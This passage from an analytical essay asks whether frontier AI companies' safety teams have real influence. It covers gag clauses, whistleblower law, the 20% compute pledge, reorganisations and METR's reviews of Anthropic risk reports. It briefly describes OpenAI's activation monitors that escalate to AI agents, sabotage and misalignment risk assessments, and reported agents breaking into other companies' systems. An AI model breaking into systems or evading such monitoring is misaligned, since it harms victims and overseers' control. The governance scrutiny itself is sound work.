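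After reporters revealed the terms that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, and by August Altman was saying it had removed the ban on criticism and the provisions for cancelling earned shares, as CapEdge reported. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited OpenAI for this but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

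Hilton was one of 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that June. They asked companies to stop penalising criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both report to the company, so neither met the request for a route to independent experts.

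Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but offering few details. The complaint was fair, but confidentiality agreements covered many of the details that would have made their warning convincing. Without a ban on criticism, people may say that a company ignored them, but a duty of confidentiality can still stop them from saying what they advised.

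Google DeepMind still had similar restrictions. On 21 October 2026 Liguori told the BBC that her British contract barred her for life from criticising Google, and Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Other staff then checked their contracts and some found the same wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September, without result.

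A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer restricted criticism after they leave. New employees still can't disparage Google while they work there. Existing contracts still contain the clause, so a later executive could decide to enforce it. One employee doubted that a court would uphold the ban but thought it could still intimidate people.

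### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. It also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

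The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The main limit is on whom an employee may tell. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not conversations with journalists or an outside researcher such as Greenblatt. Balesni's discussions with executives might qualify, but he would have to persuade a court that a proposal about future model designs described a specific and substantial danger. Staff outside safety jobs must mostly rely on an older state law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law often won't help, because much of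 what a safety team advises against is legal.

British law covers a wider range of workers. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, another breach of the law, a danger to health and safety, or certain other failures. Workers can take such information to their employer or a designated regulator fairly easily, but must meet stricter conditions before going to the press.

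The DeepMind clause therefore could not legally prevent someone from reporting a dangerous model. It might still cover much of what Liguori and Turner had to say, because a lawful contract with the Pentagon isn't a failure of the kind the act lists. Both laws are best suited to an employee with documents showing a grave danger. They do much less for someone who wants to tell the public that executives rejected sensible advice about a moderate risk, which is the information we most want.

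### Pacing the Frontier

Staff have also criticised the industry openly and kept their jobs. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that called for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research could keep up. More than 1,100 had signed by the time Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter to three chief executives, according to The Next Web. Wang later put the total at nearly 1,400 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff at frontier developers.

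In September, after Coxon resigned, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing. Korbak had posted while at OpenAI that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what it did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI punishes every critic. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have dismissed the other signatories, which counts against the simplest claim of retaliation.

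The letter was relatively safe to sign, however. A company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once, and the signatories were asking governments to slow every developer, so no company would have to lose sales to rivals. An employer can endorse such a letter without admitting a mistake or changing a launch date. Criticism of a named executive's decision would be a better test of tolerance of dissent, but the letter contained none.

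### What dissent has changed

One reply to critics of safety teams, which Wiblin shares, is that researchers are hard to replace, so ignoring them would hurt the company. He argues that public and internal pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys.

The cases partly support his view. OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within weeks of their becoming public, and Google changed its contracts for new employees 13 days after Liguori's interview. Both companies had good reason to worry about recruitment, and they conceded a point that mattered to recruits.

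But neither change required the companies to give up much. Google kept its military agreements after the petition and the resignations, and OpenAI did not reinstate the three researchers. Wiblin gives a similar example from Anthropic, which had circulated a draft federal law that, in his reading, would have made it very hard for any government to stop a reckless AI company. After fierce criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the parts limiting what states could regulate, but when he wrote, it had not agreed to let states halt the training or release of a model.

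The record so far suggests that staff who dissent are more likely to win freedom to dissent than to change expensive decisions. Some exceptions may be hidden, because an executive who drops a plan so that a valued researcher will stay has no reason to announce it. For example, opposition from some staff may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's erotic feature, although the company had several other reasons.

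### Counting departures and reading silence

People who leave a safety team, like people who leak, are an unrepresentative sample of it, because those who have lost an important argument are more likely to leave and to explain why. Public departures can also understate discontent, since some disappointed people stay because of their unsold shares, and others leave quietly because they want to work in the same small field again.

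The rate of departures avoids some of these problems, but only if we know the normal rate. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Suppose a fifth of an AI company's researchers leave in an ordinary year (an invented figure). A team of 30 would then lose six people without any special grievance, but the loss of 15 would need an explanation. The most useful comparison would be with OpenAI's other researchers over the same months, because the whole company was in turmoil after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

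Even an unusually high rate of departures could have several causes. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. According to another article in Fortune (2024), he also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

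Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both moved to Anthropic, which suggests that they had lost confidence in OpenAI but not in doing safety work at an AI developer. Other departures are less informative. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's safety systems work since 2024, was leaving as the company integrated that work with its research. We can't tell from his departure whether the change weakened the team or gave it an earlier say in decisions.

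Silence is even harder to interpret than departure. About nine in ten employees did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, if Wang's guess is right. Presumably some disagreed with it, some were afraid, and some never saw it or thought it pointless. Before OpenAI dropped its exit terms, a former employee who said nothing might have been content or protecting their shares, so a few former staff said publicly that they were not bound by such terms. This made their silence or praise easier to interpret.

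Mowshowitz surveyed reactions to the October dismissals and found that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment at all. Legal advice could explain one week of silence. But OpenAI's staff used to criticise the company under their own names, so the frequency of such posts can be compared over a longer period. If they become rare while the models still cause incidents, fear will be a better explanation than contentment.

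## Money, computing power, headcount and place in the company

Executives have to decide how many people the safety team may hire, how many chips it may use and whom it reports to, whether or not employees are willing to speak publicly.

A safety team's resources and place in the company help us judge whether it could change launches, but not whether it does. Testers who get two days with a new model and a handful of chips won't find much. Budgets also show what executives choose when safety work and product work compete for something scarce, which at an AI company is usually computing power, or compute. A rich company can hire a safety researcher without losing an engineer, but a chip running a safety experiment can't train a product at the same time.

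Outsiders rarely have figures on a safety team's resources for two consecutive years, because companies announce pledges and new teams, and journalists tend to learn a team's size when it is in trouble.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known resource figure in AI safety is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that aimed to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

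OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow when the company bought more chips. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If capacity was 1 unit in the first year and tripled every year (an invented rate), the four-year total would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. A fifth of the first year's capacity, held for four years, would be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units, or 2% of that total.

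The wording also didn't include a schedule. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these possibilities to the invented capacities.

| How one might read the pledge | Units in each of the four years | Total | Share of all 40 units |
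|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever capacity OpenAI has each year | 0.2, 0.6, 1.8, 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity every year | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, safety gets 40 times as much as under the least generous. Under the least generous, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still been on schedule.

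About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth of the 2023 capacity. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute. Executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

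Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then stopped directing the team, and no one else on it had enough standing to win arguments over chips. If the five are right, the team's budget depended on one man's standing with his colleagues, much as influence did for the ethics staff in the interview studies. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team began, which would mean that even a co-founder could not get the company to deliver what it had announced.

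Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company described this as "integrating" the group more deeply across its research, according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. OpenAI put John Schulman, another co-founder, in charge of the work.

### What OpenAI said it had promised

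In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a letter on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The company also maintained that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across OpenAI, not a single team. Altman repeated the commitment in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced, but left out the words "secured to date".

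OpenAI had some basis for this in its 2023 announcement, where it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But in that announcement it also reserved the 20% for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work to make products like ChatGPT safer. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work, OpenAI could keep much of the promise by counting chips it would have used anyway.

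The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. But the account of the refusals is fairly strong evidence. Several people told the same story, it matched what Leike said publicly when he resigned, and Kahn's sources named the executives involved. However, the sources were close to the team and may have shared its grievances, and Kahn got no answer from the other side.

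We lack a comparison with other research groups at AI companies, which all want more chips too. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), people close to OpenAI said researchers applied to top executives for computing "credits". Those who didn't work on language models were often refused or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the company's image and video generators also felt neglected. So the refusals of 2023 and 2024 may reflect a low priority for any research far from the main product, rather than a particular dislike of safety.

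That would reflect better on the executives, but it wouldn't support the claim that the team was a real check. The team had a public promise, a co-founder and a mission the company called critical, and it still lost chips to product work when they were short. One respectable explanation is that Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, thought the same chips would reduce more risk elsewhere. After Leike left, they set out an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones, and they may already have held that view in 2023. We would need the computing budgets of OpenAI's other safety teams to know whether the chips went there.

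### One safety team or many safety staff

Axios noted in 2024 that Google and Meta had also scattered their safety and responsibility staff. The companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in a separate team, while critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in decisions. Some observers saw merit in OpenAI's reorganization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, still granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

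Dispersing a safety team across other teams may make it more effective or quietly abolish it, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which has happened. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model hears about plans months before a reviewer does, and late involvement was one of the main complaints in the interview studies. But a separate team has a budget, and anyone inside the company can see when an executive cuts it. After a merger, a manager can keep moving a researcher from safety to product work, a month at a time, without changing any budget line.

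### Growing and shrinking at once

Headcounts, like the computing pledge, can give a different impression depending on the denominator. A company might have 500 employees, 50 of whom work on safety, and three years later have 4,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. It could truthfully announce that its safety team had doubled, even though the team's share of staff had fallen from 10% to 2.5%.

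We can't conclude much from either figure until we know whom the company hired. If most of the 3,500 new people sell subscriptions and answer customers' questions, there is no reason to expect the safety team to grow in proportion. Suppose the technical staff, including the safety team, grew from 200 to 400. The safety team would then make up 25% of technical staff in both years.

The size of a team that reviews launches is better measured against its workload than against the company's total staff. If a company's safety staff grew from 50 to 100 while its model releases rose from two a year to ten, the number of safety staff per release fell from 25 to 10. Automation will have made some of the work faster, but more capable models also need harder tests. A critic who wants to show neglect will cite safety staff as a share of all staff, and the company will cite the raw count, but a regulator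 would learn more from the number of safety staff per release.

### The figures from 2024 to 2026

There are fewer figures on safety teams' resources than one would expect from the arguments about them, and those figures measure different things. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), for example, counted departures among staff who worked on AGI safety, a much smaller group than everyone at OpenAI who tests models or polices their use.

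*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) introduced a second 20% figure, OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing power its new monitoring uses. Detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever anyone runs Astra.

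Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that the 20% is computing added to the model use that OpenAI monitors, and that it varies with the workload. It isn't a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers, although the article's headline referred to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of compute (an invented figure), monitoring would add 6 units, or just under 6% of the new total.

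This overhead is still a better sign than the 2023 pledge. OpenAI incurs it each time a covered model runs, so it grows with use and nobody has to argue for it every quarter. An outsider with access could also check whether the monitors were on. The timing weakens this evidence, because OpenAI adopted the rule only after the Hugging Face break-in, when it also needed better monitoring to protect itself.

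Anthropic has reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This looks expensive, since those engineers stop building things that customers would pay for. But the three kinds of work benefit different people. Better security can help prevent the theft of a dangerous model and confine an agent during a test. Privacy work protects users' data, and reliability work mostly keeps the service running, which any software company would want. Without a breakdown of the 150, we can't say how many of them reduce the dangers that a safety framework covers. It also matters whether the engineers stay in these roles after the immediate problems are fixed.

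| Figure | Who supplied it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 people at OpenAI, May 2024 | Kahn | The Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it, without the company's other safety teams |
| The majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, February 2026 | Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, in The Irish Times | "Long-term, foundational research", with no separate figure for safety |
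| About 20% extra compute at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring, as a share of the model use it watches |
| Roughly 90 people at Google, August 2026 | Press reports | One AI responsibility team |
| About 150 engineers at Anthropic | Press reports | People moved from product work to security, reliability and privacy |

None of these figures covers Meta or xAI, and none shows what share of a company's technical staff works on safety. Ranking the companies by these figures would be a mistake, because Google's headcount of 90 and OpenAI's of 25 are for teams with different jobs, at dates two years apart.

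Anyone can count a company's research papers, but safety's share of them depends on what else the company publishes. Suppose a lab publishes 200 papers a year, 20 of them on safety. If it withholds 150 of the others for commercial reasons, safety's share rises from 10% to 40% without any additional safety work. A team can also publish prominent research while short of computing power. The Superalignment team published its best-known result, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, in December 2023, while executives were refusing its requests for chips.

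### Google moves a team to global affairs

According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The team would join the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some insiders worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

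Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff feared for their access, and that Google turned down requests to stay in DeepMind. Google denies that the move will weaken the team's work, and staff have been assured that headcount and computing resources will stay the same. That assurance doesn't address their worry about access, because the team could keep all 90 people and its computing resources but still learn about new models, for example, a month later than before.

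The move also reverses Google's earlier reasoning. In 2024 its chief executive, Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams from Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness helped then, Google should be able to explain what has changed. One possible reason is that models now reach customers through so many products that a central team can follow them better. But the staff's fear of losing access is plausible, since Google used to argue that these teams should be close to the models.

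The new arrangement has some possible advantages. A reviewer who doesn't report to the people building a model may find it easier to object to it, and auditors in Gujarat became more honest once the plants they inspected no longer chose them. The transfer gives the team only part of that protection, because Google still employs everyone involved. Working near legal and policy colleagues could also help. According to the interviews, when ethics staff got their way, it was most often because lawyers supported them. The combination isn't entirely new. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a short biography, describes a DeepMind vice-president for global affairs who oversaw legal, policy, and frontier safety and governance teams.

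The problem is that an executive in charge of lobbying succeeds when governments and the public think well of Google. The team's new managers therefore have good reason to want a danger fixed before launch if customers would notice it, but if it would stay hidden for years, they may be more interested in how Google describes it. This is close to the critics' view of a safety team as a reputational asset, although a reporting line alone can't prove them right.

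The evidence that would settle the matter concerns access and decisions:

- **When the team first gets a new model.** If it had eight weeks with each model before the transfer and has three afterwards, the staff were right to worry about access.
- **Who reviews projects.** Helen King, who leads the team, co-chairs DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that evaluates the lab's research and projects, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If she loses that seat, or the council stops seeing projects early, the team will have lost more than an office.
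- **What the staff do all day.** If people who used to test models now mostly prepare briefings for officials, the headcount will be intact and the function will not.
- **Whether unwelcome findings still get out.** A team that continues to publish results that embarrass Gemini has probably kept some independence.
- **What happens to its advice.** A record of costly recommendations before and after September would be the best evidence of all, provided that the team's willingness to make them hadn't changed.

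Even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to the transfer. On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced wider changes at DeepMind. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start a company, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. The whole lab might therefore have less say over launches in 2027, whichever department its responsibility team belonged to. Comparing the transferred team with safety staff who remain in DeepMind would help separate the effect of the transfer from that of the wider changes.

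### Relabelling and research with two uses

A company can report more safety spending without spending more, by broadening what it counts as safety. The broader count can be honest, since engineers who stop spam, secure servers or reduce a chatbot's factual errors do prevent harm, and a manager could reasonably include them. But when the definition broadens from one year to the next, the two years' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's pledge is the clearest known case, since its scope grew in a year from aligning superintelligence to safety efforts across the company.

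Relabelling can also make a company look worse than it is. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, the count of dedicated safety researchers fell by 25, but some of them may have continued the same experiments under another manager. A critic who counts only teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names will treat every team merger as a cut.

Some work is hard to classify because it serves both the product and safety. Superalignment planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute. A machine that can do alignment research could presumably do other AI research too, and by 2026 Chen was describing an "automated researcher" as the overall aim of OpenAI's long-term research. A company could honestly count the chips for such a project under safety, product development or both.

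A more useful test is to ask what the company would still fund if the work had no safety benefit. It would still train its chatbot to follow instructions, because customers want that. It would probably not pay for a search for hidden goals that no customer has complained about, or for monitoring that slows every training run. Spending of the second kind is better evidence of the company's priorities, for the same reason that costly advice is the better test of a real check. But work can move from the second kind to the first over time. Once agents began breaking into other companies' systems, monitoring them became something a purely commercial developer would also want.

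### Large teams without authority

Even accurate figures on real safety work measure a team's capacity, not its authority. A company might prefer a large team without power to a small one, because it produces more papers, attracts more recruits and delays nothing. The bank studies raised the similar possibility that creating a risk officer post does little unless the officer has high rank.

Size and authority are related, though. A team of three can't review ten launches a year, however much the chief executive respects it, and a team that can't get chips can't produce the test results it needs to win an argument. Very low resources are therefore good evidence that a team is not much of a check, while generous resources show only that it could be one. Changes in resources are more informative than their level. A company that cuts its safety team's computing budget just after the team has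 opposed a launch gives its staff reason to expect that opposition will be punished.

### Disclosures that would make trends readable

None of the following would require a company to publish its research or the size of its data centres.

- **Headcount with a fixed definition.** The company would say how many people work mainly on alignment, dangerous-capability tests, safeguards, security and policy, next to its total technical staff. It would separate new hires from people transferred or renamed.
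- **Restated history.** After a reorganisation, it would recalculate earlier years under the new definition, as listed companies do when they change the divisions in their accounts.
- **Compute used, and not only promised.** The figure would be a share of all the compute used in the same period, with separate lines for safety research, testing before launch and monitoring.
- **Requests and refusals.** The company would report what fraction of the compute that safety teams asked for they received, and the same fraction for other research groups. This is the comparison missing from the Superalignment story.
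- **Publication counts with a method.** Someone outside the company would classify the papers, and the company would say how many safety papers it had held back.
- **Reporting lines.** Readers would learn who sets the head of safety's pay, who can cut the team's budget, and how long before each launch the team received the final model.

Companies will object that rivals could infer their plans from compute figures. Publishing shares or index numbers instead of totals would mostly avoid this, since "safety research used 4% of our compute this year and 6% last year" reveals little about the total. For anything more sensitive, the outside assessors that OpenAI has agreed to admit could check the records and publish only whether the company's figures were right. They would need the raw allocation data, not a selection made by the company.

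## Company safety documents and reviews by outsiders

AI companies publish few figures about their safety teams but a lot of writing about safety. Much of that writing only describes what a company believes and does. Some of it contains promises the company can break, or claims about risk that a reviewer with enough access can dispute.

### What the companies write

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe safety in public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results per company, finishing in July 2025. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates on policies, committees and other measures, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help pages or research documents.

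They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes a distribution of power seem normal. They labelled passages first by subject, such as who is responsible for preventing misuse, and then by rhetorical strategy, such as a metaphor or an appeal to expertise. Finally, they looked for patterns across the documents and for what the companies left out.

Researchers found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies put their own committees and frameworks at the centre of governance. They supported regulation if it was light, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word. They drew comparisons with nuclear power and aviation, and presented safety as a process that nobody can complete before release.

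The companies also cited their safety committees and teams as proof that they take responsibility. This fits the view that such teams supply legitimacy, but it does little to show whether the teams act as real checks, because a company whose safety team recently stopped a launch could publish the same sentence about "independent checks" as a company whose team has never stopped anything.

The method also relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. De and colleagues see "shared responsibility" as a way to spread blame, but responsibility is partly shared, since users do misuse models and only governments can pass laws. One of the three researchers applied the final labels to the whole collection, so someone else might have labelled some passages differently.

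### Promises that became inconvenient

We learn more from a promise than from a description because we can see what happens when the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain one of the industry's strongest promises. In its October 2024 announcement of a revised policy, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company restated its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

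Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

The case for the change is that a pause by one developer does little good if less careful developers keep going, because the most capable models then come from companies with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

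This is a reasonable argument about the world's safety, but Anthropic's new condition removes most of the promise's value as a signal. A company loses little by pausing when it is far ahead and much more when rivals are close behind. The condition releases Anthropic from pausing when rivals are close, which is when outsiders would have learned most about its priorities from a pause. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

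Critics had also complained about an earlier revision. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without fully keeping this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching those capabilities. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in its main list of revisions.

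These revisions probably weakened Anthropic's safety staff in one respect, because an employee who wants to delay a model can no longer cite an unconditional promise to stop. But the revisions don't show that executives overruled the safety team, since safety staff may have drafted version 3.0 because they thought the old pledge unwise or impossible to keep. We would need to know what they advised before counting the revision as evidence about their influence.

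Anthropic's later conduct also complicates the criticism, because two months after dropping the pledge it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy didn't require this. And outsiders know of no occasion on which the old pledge made the company stop training a model.

### Scorecards

Several organisations grade the companies. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or slightly lower.

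In its survey answers for the July 2025 edition, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI confirmed that METR, Apollo Research and other outsiders had tested its o3 model before release. It said they had received early versions as well as the launch candidates. Grades based on these answers can measure whether the tests took place, but not whether OpenAI would have released o3 in the same form without them.

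Anthropic's answers for the Winter edition, also published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), include a section on whistleblowing. Under the instructions, companies whose rules differ by region were to answer for the policy that covers most of their frontier AI staff. A company could therefore describe good protection for most employees and omit worse terms for a minority abroad.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept their promises to the American government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with most companies getting zero. Some may have neglected this, but even a company that protects its weights well has reason not to disclose how.

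Both scorecards mainly reward having a policy and telling people about it, so they are useful for finding companies that have done neither. Among the leading developers, a higher mark could reflect a stronger safety team, a more open company or a better-staffed policy department. A scorecard would better measure a safety team's influence if it gave points for publishing safety advice that executives had rejected, since a company can't do that just by writing another policy.

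### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published its own assessments and let employees and outsiders comment publicly on some of them. In October 2025, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and the other by METR.

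An internal review gives staff an approved way to disagree with their employer in public, which few companies offer. But safety researchers wrote the assessment and other safety researchers reviewed it, so the exchange shows how carefully they check one another's work but not what happens when they disagree with an executive who wants to launch. Anthropic also risked fairly little by allowing the review, because the assessment had reached a reassuring conclusion.

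METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the drafts with and without redactions, then asked for more private evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation. Anthropic revised its report several times during this process, and METR also revised its review. METR accepted the report's conclusion and thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance.

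The next review was similar. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and another that it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR had the full report, so it could also judge the redactions.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people answer such questions unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the wider argument, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and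 add to the danger, long before it automated the work completely.

METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR had other reasons for agreeing, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. It advised Anthropic to run larger surveys with better questions and to report evidence that would give earlier warning.

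METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, but METR recommended that readers refer to its original review. Both reviews came out in May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so they could improve the report and perhaps the next survey but were too late to affect that launch.

### A disagreement over a threshold

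METR's reviews of the next Risk Report, from August 2026, were more consequential. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made small edits after its comments but did not change their conclusions.

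For the section on automated research, METR had much more information. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference. Members of the METR team disagreed about some details.

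METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

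This disagreement matters more than a miscounted survey answer because it is about whether one of the company's own rules applies. A threshold gives safety staff authority only if somebody admits that the company has reached it.

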